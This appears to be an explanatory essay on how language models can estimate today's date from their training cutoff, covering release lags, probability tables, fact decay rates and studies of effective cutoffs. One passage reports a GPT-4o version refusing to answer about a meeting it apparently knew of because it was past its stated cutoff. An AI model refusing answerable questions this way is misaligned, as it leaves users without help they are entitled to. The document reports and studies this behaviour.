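The recent text is also less reliable because much of it is early reports. For the last quarter before the cutoff, the training data may include only the first estimate of GDP growth, or a criminal charge but not the verdict. An economist expects revisions and replaces the old figures when they arrive, but a model's weights keep the early information until the developer retires the model.

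### How long models take to arrive and how long they last

Developers publish most of the dates a model would need for a better estimate. OpenAI's specification pages *GPT-5* and *GPT-6 Astra* give those models' knowledge cutoffs to the day, and its *Changelog* gives Astra's release date. OpenAI also lists when it will shut models down. Anthropic and Google give cutoffs to the month, so the lags below for their models run from the end of that month.

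| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Lag in days | End of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 182 | 5 January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 311 | 11 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | June 2025 | 121–150 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 60 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 150 | 30 June 2027 or later |
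| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 | none announced |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 54 | 24 July 2027 or later |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 132 | 9 November 2027 or later |

Some of the release dates are approximate. The dates for Opus 3, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 come from the models' full names. The dates for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 are one year before their earliest retirement dates, assuming that Anthropic set those exactly one year after release, as it did for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the date of Google's latest update, so some users may have had a version of the model before then.

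The lags range from under two months to more than ten, with a median between four and five. OpenAI's lag fell from 311 days for GPT-5 to 126 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both have a cutoff of June 2026, but the lag for Fable 5.2 was more than twice as long.

The lag before release also depends on which cutoff one counts from. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in mid-October 2025, 76 days after the end of its training data but 229 days after the end of what Anthropic considers its reliable knowledge. So a model should not apply a lag measured from the end of one developer's training data to another developer's "reliable" cutoff.

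Service lives vary even more. GPT-5 will have been available for sixteen months when OpenAI shuts it down. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 was due to run for forty months, until 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. An earlier version, from March 2023, lasted three years.

Averaging the lifespans of retired models underestimates how long models last, because it leaves out the models that will last longest, which are still running. This week's illnesses seem to have short reporting delays for much the same reason. Google, for example, had not announced a retirement date for Gemini 3.5 Flash when it listed the model in May 2026. Statisticians include such a model by counting it as having lasted *at least* as long as it has so far.

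### A worked estimate

Suppose a model knows that its training cutoff is the end of June 2026 but has no other information about the date. Assume that release lags of 3, 6 and 12 months are equally likely, and that people use the model evenly for 12 months after release. These lags are round numbers that cover most of the range in the table. Even use for 12 months is also a simplification, because many models stay available for longer but lose users once a successor comes out.

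With a lag of 3 months, the model is in use from October 2026 to September 2027; with 6 months, from January to December 2027; and with 12 months, from July 2027 to June 2028. Each of these histories has a weight of 1/3, spread evenly over its 12 months, so each month gets 1/36 for every history in which the model is in use that month.

| Period | Months after the cutoff | Lags for which the model is in use | Probability |
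|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3/36 |
| January–June 2027 | 6 to 12 | 3 and 6 | 12/36 |
| July–September 2027 | 12 to 15 | 3, 6 and 12 | 9/36 |
| October–December 2027 | 15 to 18 | 6 and 12 | 6/36 |
| January–June 2028 | 18 to 24 | 12 | 6/36 |

The rows add up to 3/36 (8%) for 2026, 27/36 (75%) for 2027, and 6/36 (17%) for 2028. The first two rows total 15/36, and each month of the third adds 3/36, so the total reaches one half after one more month. The median is therefore 13 months after the cutoff, at the end of July 2027. Halfers and thirders agree on these figures because each history contains the same number of conversations.

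If we instead assume lags of 2, 4 and 5 months, which are closer to the recent rows of the table of real models, the probability is 19% for 2026 and 81% for 2027. The median moves more than three months earlier, to the second half of April 2027, but 2027 remains the best guess for the year.

Assuming a longer period of use changes the estimate more. If we keep the original lags but assume 24 months of even use, the probability of 2027 drops to 42% and 2028 becomes slightly more likely, at 46%. Most of the remaining 13% goes to 2029. The estimate also depends a good deal on whether people use a model evenly until it retires. If 90% of use falls in the first year and 10% in the second, 2027 is again the most likely year, at 68%, with 2028 at about 23%.

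None of these versions makes 2026, the year of the cutoff, the most likely year, but a January cutoff could. If the cutoff is the end of January 2026 and the lags are 2, 4 and 5 months, 2026 gets 22/36, or 61%, and 2027 gets the rest. With the same cutoff and the original lags, 2027 is still ahead, at 61% to 36%. If the cutoff is the end of December 2026, the original lags give 58% to 2028 and 42% to 2027. Adding a year to the cutoff year is therefore a good rule for a cutoff in the middle of the year but less reliable for one near either end of the year.

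### Which single date to give

A user who asks for the year usually wants one answer, and the best one depends on both the probabilities and how bad each mistake would be. If every wrong answer is equally bad, the model should name the most likely year, which here is 2027, with a probability of 3/4. If the user wants a month, the most likely ones are July, August and September 2027, but each has a probability of only 1/12. A model that names a month will be wrong at least 11 times in 12, so it is better to give only the year unless the task needs more precision.

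Sometimes a small error does less harm than a large one. If the harm grows in proportion to the error, the best estimate is the median, the end of July 2027. If it grows with the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean, which in this example is also 13 months after the cutoff.

Errors in one direction can be worse than errors in the other. Suppose someone asks whether to throw out a medicine that expires in September 2027. If the model's assumed date is too early, the person may take an expired medicine. If it is too late, they waste a usable one. Let an estimate that is too early cost three times as much per month as one that is too late. The model should then move its estimate later as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected cost, and the two balance when

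P(today is earlier than the estimate) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

That point comes 16.5 months after the cutoff, in mid-November 2027, so the model should treat the medicine as expired.

An estimate that is too late can also do more harm than one that is too early. A customer who wrongly hears that a guarantee has run out may give up a valid claim, whereas one who wrongly hears that it is still valid loses a few minutes on a phone call. If a late estimate is three times as harmful, the model should choose the date for which there is a 0.25 probability that the true date is earlier. That date is 9 months after the cutoff, at the end of March 2027. It is more than seven months earlier than the date the model should use in the previous case, although its beliefs are the same in both. In either case, it would be better to tell the user to check the date on the label against a calendar.

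### Models that nobody can retire

When a developer has published a model's weights, private copies give the model a service life with no definite end. Suppose that in the worked example 80% of conversations follow the original pattern, and the other 20% take place on private copies that people use evenly for five years after release. The probabilities become:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 or later |
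|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service only | 8% | 75% | 17% | 0% |
| With 20% of use on private copies | 7% | 63% | 17% | 12% |

The best guess for the year is still 2027, and the median moves only from 13 months after the cutoff to about 14. The mean moves from 13 months to nearly 18, because it depends on how far away the late dates are. If a developer trained such a model to minimise squared errors, a minority of late users would shift the answer for everyone else by almost five months.

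The late users matter more for estimating how wrong the model might be. To give a date that has a 95% chance of not having passed yet, the model can choose the start of May 2028 if private copies are excluded, but has to go to the end of October 2030 if they are included.

Closed models can also remain in use after they are retired. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point. If it does, a model from 2024 could be answering questions in the 2030s.

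### What a nowcaster knows and a model doesn't

The philosophers' rules and the nowcasters' methods mostly address different parts of the problem. Elga's indifference principle supports giving equal weight to conversations that a model can't tell apart, but we need records of earlier models to estimate whether a model is more likely to reach the public after two months or after ten. Once we have used those records to estimate how likely each history is and how many conversations it contains, an equal split among the conversations in each history is enough to produce the 8%, 75% and 17%.

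Nowcasters also check their accuracy. The Atlanta Fed can compare every final nowcast with the official estimate and improve its code between quarters. A language model never finds out whether its guesses were right, but its developer can ask it for the date in test conversations throughout the time it is in use and compare its answers with the actual date.

The Brier score is one way to score such answers. For each possible year, it squares the difference between the model's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the actual year and 0 for any other, then adds up the results. Lower scores are better. If conversations follow the pattern in the worked example, the 8/75/17 estimate scores 0.40 on average. A model that is always certain of 2027 scores 0.50, and one that is always certain of 2026 scores 1.83.

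A language model differs from a nowcaster mainly in not knowing today's date. The health department can divide by 40% because it knows that two days have passed, and the Atlanta Fed knows which quarter it is estimating. The model can correct its training text in the same way, using the time from an event to the cutoff as the delay. It has no reports from after the cutoff to correct. In the terms of Giannone and colleagues, all its series stop together, so the method can only forecast. An ordinary forecast is for a known date, but the model also has to estimate how far ahead it is forecasting.

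A developer can turn this back into an ordinary nowcasting problem by supplying the date. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI added an experimental setting, off by default, to its interface for building agents that periodically reminds the model of the current time.

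## What can be inferred from having no memory of an event

A model can use a clock to work out how long ago its training text ended, but not what has happened since. When a user mentions a war or a resignation that the model doesn't remember, the model has to decide whether the missing memory is evidence against the claim. People often doubt that something happened because they haven't heard about it, and they are usually right to. Whether a model can reason the same way depends mostly on whether the event would have come before or after its training cutoff.

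### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed this kind of reasoning, which gives one of his essays its title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). A paper that builds on his analysis, *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague saying that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because the *New York Times* would have reported it and she would have seen the report.

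Goldberg sets five conditions for Victoria to know that there is no war. A source must report on such matters, it must be reliable at finding them out and publishing them, and it must have had enough time to do so. Victoria must not have come across any report of a war, and she must be in a position to receive one, which she wouldn't be if her internet connection were down. Her belief can still be justified when one of these conditions occasionally fails. If the newspapers happened to be unable to publish for an hour, she would still be justified in dismissing the rumour, because she is right about how news normally reaches her, but she wouldn't know that it was false.

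The reasoning fails when news coverage is worse than the person thinks. In another example from the same paper, Jim, a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects this because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*, but the claim is true and the newspaper hasn't reported it. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg recalls a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply, saying he would have heard about it. But if you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't.

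Coverage of fine detail is also poor. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, considers a video claiming that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, instead of the accepted 2.5 to 4. The lack of news reports doesn't give a layperson reason to dismiss the video, because no newspaper would cover such a small revision.

A model's sources are the people who wrote its training text. Goldberg's condition about time begins to fail in the last months before the cutoff, because people have had little time to write about those events. After the cutoff, the model can no longer receive reports, however good the newspapers are. It can't tell by introspection whether it is missing reports. Levy points out that relying on coverage wrongly may feel the same as relying on it rightly. Similarly, a model has no memory of a war that never happened and none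 of a war that began after its cutoff. To tell whether it could have heard of a supposed event, it has to compare the event's date with its cutoff date.

### How much silence is worth

Textbooks traditionally treat "there is no evidence for it, so it is false" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some versions are legitimate and that the bad textbook examples are just weak. Bayes' rule shows how strong a given argument is.

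Let *p* be the prior probability that an event happened, and let *c* be the coverage, the probability that the model would have learned of the event if it had happened. If it did happen, the probability of silence is 1 − *c*. If it didn't, silence is certain, leaving aside hoaxes. Therefore

P(event | silence) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

For a claim with a prior of 5% and coverage of 95%, this is 0.0025 / 0.9525, or about 0.3%. After the cutoff, *c* is 0, so the formula gives *p* and the claim's probability stays at 5%.

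Coverage declines gradually as the cutoff approaches. Suppose a model would pick up an average of six mentions of a certain kind of event once everything about it had been written. The event is covered if the model picks up at least one. If the mentions are independent, the probability of picking up none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number available by the cutoff. The next table applies this to a cutoff at the end of June 2026, using the previous section's illustrative pace of writing, where a tenth of the text exists after a month and half after a year.

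| When the event would have happened | July 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mentions picked up | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Coverage | 95% | 88% | 70% | 45% | 0% |
| Probability after silence, starting from 5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 5% |

Fame matters at least as much as timing. An event that gets ten times as much writing has 99.8% coverage even in June 2026, while one that gets a tenth as much has only 26% after a full year. A model with this cutoff can be sure that no earthquake destroyed a capital city in spring 2026, but not that a small town kept its mayor throughout 2025.

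Users often don't say when something happened. For example, an event might have a prior probability of 5% and, if it happened, be equally likely to have happened in July 2025 or after the cutoff. Having no memory of it lowers its probability only to 2.7%. If it did happen, the missing memory makes it 95% likely that it happened after the cutoff.

### Doubting a claim on its merits

If a user reports that Canada declared war on the United States in 2027, a model whose training text ended in June 2026 can't reason as Victoria did. It can still find the claim hard to believe, because the two countries are close allies and such wars are extremely rare.

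Suppose users are twenty times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't. A user's report then raises the probability of a minister's resignation from 5% to 51%, but raises the probability of a war from one in 100,000 to only 0.02%. The model should therefore doubt the war and consider the resignation about as likely as not. But if it also counted its lack of any memory of the resignation as evidence against it, as though it would still remember 95% of such events, the 51% would fall to 5%. Models that deny real events may be making this mistake.

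Plausibility is an imperfect guide to whether an event happened, too, because some unlikely events do happen. If 200 independent developments each have a 1% chance of occurring in the year after the cutoff, the chance that at least one occurs is 87%. Users will ask about the ones that did occur, so a model should expect to hear a fair amount of true news that it would have considered improbable.

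A web search lets the model find reports of events that happened after its training data ends. If a search for the war finds nothing, that is very strong evidence against it, since every newspaper would be covering it. Finding nothing about a resignation supposedly announced this morning is much weaker evidence, because the report may not have reached the search engine yet.

### Scheduled events with unknown results

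Without a search or information from the user, a model has to guess what has changed since its training cutoff, and how it should guess depends on what information is missing. The easiest case is a scheduled event. The final of the football World Cup was due on 19 July 2026, so training data ending in late June could include the date but not the winner. If a model trained on that data can't have been released before October, it should treat the final as past and assign probabilities to the possible winners. It should say "I don't know who won" rather than "The final has not taken place yet".

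The model may not know whether an event further ahead has happened. The worked estimate of the date, which had a median of 13 months after the cutoff, gives a 58% chance that the end of June 2027 has passed. The model should give an election due on that day about the same chance of having taken place, or slightly less because events are sometimes postponed, as the 2020 Olympics were to 2021.

### Facts that usually persist

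Nobody announces in advance that a minister will resign in March, but ministers do get replaced at a fairly predictable rate. If a post changes hands at a constant rate of ρ times a year, the probability that the same person still holds it after *t* years is e^(−ρ*t*). With a yearly replacement rate of 20%, the probability after 13 months is

e^(−0.2 × 13/12) = e^(−0.217) ≈ 0.81

So the officeholder in the training data is still in post with a probability of about 81%. (If 20% means that exactly a fifth of officeholders have gone by the end of each year, the figure is 79%.)

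The 13 months in the worked estimate are uncertain. Today could be anywhere from 3 to 24 months after the cutoff, and the officeholder's chance of still being in post falls from 95% to 67% over that range. Averaging over the possible dates gives 81% again, so the uncertainty about the date hardly matters for a single question. It matters more for a list, where mistakes tend to occur together because every answer depends on the same unknown date. If the model named ten ministers, it would get an average of 0.5 wrong at 3 months and 3.3 wrong at 24 months.

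The date matters more for jobs that change hands more often. If football coaches last a year on average, the chance that a coach is still in the job drops from 78% after 3 months to 14% after 24, and averages 37% over that range. The old name is probably wrong, though it may still be the most likely single answer.

A constant rate also doesn't account for scheduled changes. A president with a fixed four-year term is very unlikely to leave in the second year and may be certain to leave at the end of the fourth, so a model should use the date of the next inauguration, if available, instead of an average rate.

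### Predicting how long facts last

Researchers have tried to get language models to estimate the rates. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced the task of predicting how long a given fact will remain true. The paper used real search queries with answers from both 2018 and 2021. Over those three years, 48% of the answers changed, and the accuracy of a model trained on the 2018 answers fell from 36% to 17%.

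Zhang and Choi trained small language models to estimate how long facts stay true, using dated facts from the database Wikidata and news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract". The best model came within three years of the actual duration for 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. When more time had passed than the predicted duration, Zhang and Choi lowered a question-answering model's confidence, which reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy by 50–60%.

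For simplicity, the rule leaves out how long a fact had already been true. If a four-year term began three years before the training data ended, it has one year left, but the rule treats the fact as current for another four. Using a constant replacement rate avoids this error only by assuming that time already served makes no difference, which is wrong for fixed terms.

*Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) is about whether a second statement lengthens or shortens how long a first one stays relevant. For example, "my flight is delayed" lengthens how long "I'm at the airport" stays relevant. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues tested whether twelve language models could tell questions with lasting answers from questions whose answers change. They also trained a small classifier to do this, and it did better than earlier methods.

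*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts about 4,000 questions into twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never", because a two-way division can't separate an answer that changes every hour from one that changes every decade. The best of the six models tested, Google's Gemma 3, matched the reference class 52% of the time and came within one class of it 79% of the time. Another language model produced the reference labels, and human judges agreed with only 76% of those they checked, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers.

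How fast a fact changes can depend on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and not at all for years afterwards. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma such questions in two contexts that called for different rate-of-change classes, and it got both right only 15% of the time. A model that learns one typical rate for each kind of fact will therefore be badly wrong when things are changing fast.

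Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested the constant-rate formula in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. The facts they used covered company ownership and who held posts such as head of government and football coach. They estimated each fact's rate of change from its history before the cutoff. Given one fact that had changed since the cutoff and one that hadn't, the formula gave the changed one a higher risk of being outdated 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measures of the models' own uncertainty picked out the changed fact only 49–56% of the time. A model can therefore be as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one.

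The researchers did better with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On the same facts, it ranked the pair correctly about 90% of the time. It also reached 78% for facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where the formula has no information to use. Someone who could check only a fifth of the answers would catch 63% of the outdated ones using the probe and 49% using the formula. The probe's scores begin to rise for changes shortly before the cutoff, as expected if the training text contains little about them.

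The models were fairly small, with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, and the probe needed examples of facts already known to have changed. The models' answers hardly reflected the information it found. A developer could use such a probe to decide when to run a search, but a model answering on its own still needs something like the replacement rate.

### Quantities that drift

An exchange rate changes all the time, so a model has to estimate how far it has moved. If its movements are unpredictable, the last known value remains the best estimate, and the likely error grows with the square root of the time elapsed. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 8% after a year, it is 4% after 3 months, 8.3% after 13 months and 11.3% after two years. Because the square of the error grows in proportion to time, averaging over the dates in the worked estimate also gives a typical error of 8.3%,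 though very large errors become somewhat more likely.

Prices also usually follow a trend, and a model should adjust its estimate to match. If a coffee cost 3.00 at the cutoff and prices rise by 3% a year, the best estimate 13 months later is 3.10. Repeating the old price would be a small but predictable error.

Some quantities change in steps. Piryani and colleagues mention the European Central Bank's interest rate, which changes only when the bank's council decides to change it. A model can use how often the council meets to estimate how many decisions it has missed. Their other economic example is US inflation, for which people may need much more frequent updates during a crisis, when a range based on quiet years would be too narrow.

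### Developments nobody had conceived of

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. Imagine a language model trained only on text up to the end of 1894. A physicist asks it why photographic plates stored near his electrical apparatus have turned foggy, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a light leak and 0.4 to faulty chemicals. X-rays aren't among the possibilities it is considering, so it hasn't assigned them any probability, not even 0.

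Economists call this *unawareness*, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty. Conditionalization rules out some possibilities on a list and scales up the rest, but it can't add one. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Karni and Vierø proposed that when the list grows, the new possibility should take its probability from the old ones in proportion, so that they keep their relative likelihoods. If the physicist explains that a new kind of ray may be responsible and the model gives this 0.2, the light leak falls to 0.48 and the chemicals to 0.32, which is still a ratio of three to two. Ruling the rays out again would restore 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule is Bayesian updating in reverse.

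Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, including that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which actions she is considering. They distinguish between becoming aware of new actions, new consequences, and new links between the two. Learning that a familiar drug cures a disease nobody had tried it on would reveal a new link, one that had seemed impossible. A discovery can also rule out old possibilities, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to allow for that.

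The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get, so the 0.2 has to be chosen on other grounds. Keeping the old ratio isn't always sensible. The model may have favoured a light leak only because it could think of no other reason why the fogged plates were all near the apparatus. The rays explain that equally well, so their probability should come mainly from what the model had assigned to the light leak.

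A model might try to prepare by reserving some credence for "something else". It could give the light leak 0.57, the chemicals 0.38 and something else 0.05. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces a debate in which the statistician L. J. Savage suggests adding such an entry to the list. Barnard objects that nobody can say how probable the data would be if "something else" were true. Dennis Lindley, another statistician, calls the objection a red herring.

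Barnard's objection is a serious problem in the example of the physicist's plates. Suppose one plate shows the outline of a key that was lying on its box, and that this has a probability of 0.02 given a light leak and 0.01 given faulty chemicals. The products are 0.0114 and 0.0038, so the leak is now three times as likely as the chemicals. For "something else", the product is 0.05 × *q*, where *q* is the unknown probability of the outline given some other cause. The probability of "something else" is then 3% if *q* is 0.01, 25% if *q* is 0.1, and 77% if *q* is 1. The model can be used to compare the two explanations it includes, but not to calculate the probability that both are wrong.

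The reserve is more useful before any such evidence comes in, because the model can roughly estimate its size from past surprises. If an unforeseen kind of treatment has appeared for some disease about once every ten years, the chance of another within 13 months is about 10%. The model should then be no more than 90% confident that its list of the kinds of treatment is complete. If a user mentions one that isn't on the list, the reserve is a reason to take the claim seriously, but the model will need to learn what the treatment does from the user or a search.

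## Whether models know their own cutoff and the current year

A model needs to know when its training text ended to judge how much it can infer from not remembering something, or to estimate today's date by counting forward. The end date is hard to infer from the text itself, which contains little about its own final months. A model can repeat a cutoff that its developer taught it in post-training, but that date may be wrong, and the model's knowledge may end earlier for some subjects than for others. Researchers have measured when models' knowledge ends and compared the results with the models' stated cutoffs. They have made similar comparisons for the current year.

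### Old pages in new training data

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). It opens with the example of someone who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, not realising that the model's version of the tax code is from 2022. The paper defines the effective cutoff separately for each source of text, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. Others have since used the term for the last date about which a model can answer questions of a given kind.

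Cheng and colleagues measure the match with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. If the model gives the successive words of a text the probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on up to p(N), then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(*i*))

A model's perplexity is 20 if it gives every word a probability of 1/20, and 5 if it gives every word a probability of 1/5. Perplexity tends to be lowest for text that appeared in the model's training data, especially if it appeared many times.

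The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The Pile, a public collection of training text, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the models trained on it best matched the March 2020 versions, as expected. The RedPajama models best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023.

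Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the public training data. One is that new collections of web pages contain many old pages. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, an archive that regularly saves a large part of the web, and its 2023 collections include copies of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions that predate 2023.

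The other reason is that deduplication software misses many duplicates. Two copies of a page can both survive if they differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Older versions therefore appear in the training data many times, while the newest usually appears once. The developers of one Falcon model excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

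Duplicates can also make a model more current. The Pile's creators deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, the sharp low point in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

Outsiders can't check the causes in the same way for most commercial models. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), published by Ai2, which develops the open Olmo models, researcher Marc Marone says his team also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify the findings.

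A model can have read a recent fact and still give an older answer. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) uses about 20,000 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues then trained it further on the 2022 answers to 5,000 questions that it had already shown some ability to answer correctly. On other questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%, although the prompts didn't mention a date, so much of the newer knowledge must have been in the weights already. Training it to give answers for 2010 also worked. The model therefore seems to have stored answers from many different years and to favour one period by default.

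### Several cutoffs in one model

Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities a model gives to each word of a text, which many companies don't release. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,713 questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025, on facts that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human judges. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the tested model's average score drops sharply.

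xAI's Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until November 2024 and then fell quickly, in line with its stated cutoff of that month. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice. It averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Over the same periods, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 29% to 47% and then to 95%. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but doesn't indicate the first.

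Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to stages of training, with a main stage ending in early 2023 and a smaller amount of newer text added later. But in their results, eleven of the models, from nine companies, have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training within a week of each other. It seems more likely that the questions changed at that point, or that web archives used by all the companies did.

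Refusals can also make an effective cutoff look too early. Post-training may teach a model to decline questions about anything after its official cutoff, even if it has read about some of it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give a possible example. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. They can't rule out that the model guessed well, because in October the press was already discussing a visit.

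Most of the evidence, however, suggests that models' knowledge ends before the stated cutoff. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models only a month and asked twenty times what had happened to the market. Jia defined a model's effective cutoff as the last month for which it gave an outcome in more than a tenth of its replies. For some models, this was up to eight months before the stated cutoff. Three small models kept naming outcomes indefinitely, but they were right no more often than chance, so Jia reports no cutoff for them.

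### What models answer when asked for their cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff. Of the 23 models whose developers had stated one, 6 gave the same month as the developer and the other 17 gave an earlier date. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 instead of August 2023, and Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early.

The largest errors may come from training on text about older models. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI states. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and people have posted many of its replies online. A newer model trained on those replies could repeat the date as its own.

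A model that places its cutoff too early will also estimate too early a date for today. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 as its cutoff instead of January 2025. Adding the 13 months from the worked estimate would give May 2025, the month Anthropic released it. Adding them to the correct cutoff would give February 2026.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

A model might misstate its cutoff and still be able to tell whether it knows a particular fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called FinDendro. The paper focuses on backtesting, in which researchers have a model "predict" past market movements to see how well it forecasts. The test is invalid if the model already knows what happened. Researchers try to prevent this by relying on the stated cutoff, by asking the model what it knows, or by telling it to answer as of an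 earlier date.

FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 interest-rate outcomes from the Federal Reserve. Qian and colleagues use the economic figures as first published, so that later revisions don't make a correct memory look wrong.

Each fact appears in three tasks. In the first, the model must pick the right value from a short list. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. In the second, each value is listed twice, once as something the model knows and once as a guess, and the model picks one option. It has to recall the value in one version of this task and predict it in another. The third task is the same as the prediction version, except that the model is told to assume that today is the last day of the month before.

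Some questions are easy to answer without remembering the month they ask about. For 47% of the numerical facts, repeating the previous month's figure leads to the right option, so the researchers excluded these facts when scoring knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts.

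| Model | Correct answers | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first two columns cover different sets of facts, because Qian and colleagues counted claims over all 2,226. Their figures imply that GPT-5 claims to know about 45% of the 1,340 scored facts, which is still far below 76%.

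GPT-5's 61% accuracy on facts it says it doesn't know combines two periods. Its knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024. It says it doesn't know any of the facts from after that, and it gets 33% of them right. Of the earlier facts it says it doesn't know, it gets 75% right. If it guessed correctly 33% of the time whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have to know about 63% of those earlier facts, since 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.33 = 0.75.

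In one case, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then picked the correct one, $55.51. The gap between correct answers (59%) and claims to know (5%) is widest for share prices. Such a denial isn't necessarily false, since a person who couldn't recall a price might still recognise it in a list of four, and might say "I know this" only when sure. GPT-5 is right 95% of the time when it does claim to know, which suggests that it applies a strict standard. Researchers who ran a backtest using only the facts that GPT-5 denied knowing would still be testing its memory.

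Smaller and older models tend to make the opposite error and claim to know more than they do. Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, claims to know 71% of the facts, but its answers are not much better than chance. Llama-3.3-70B also claims to know slightly more than it gets right, and it continues to claim knowledge well past the point where its answers become guesses.

Qian and colleagues define the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015–2020. For a model with 67% accuracy for those years, the midpoint is 47%. They define the end of its claimed knowledge as the last quarter in which it claims to know at least half as often as it does for 2015–2020. The next table compares these dates with the stated cutoffs and, for two models, with the drops that Pęzik and colleagues found using news questions.

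| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff given by the model | Financial knowledge ends | Claims end | Drops on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | – |
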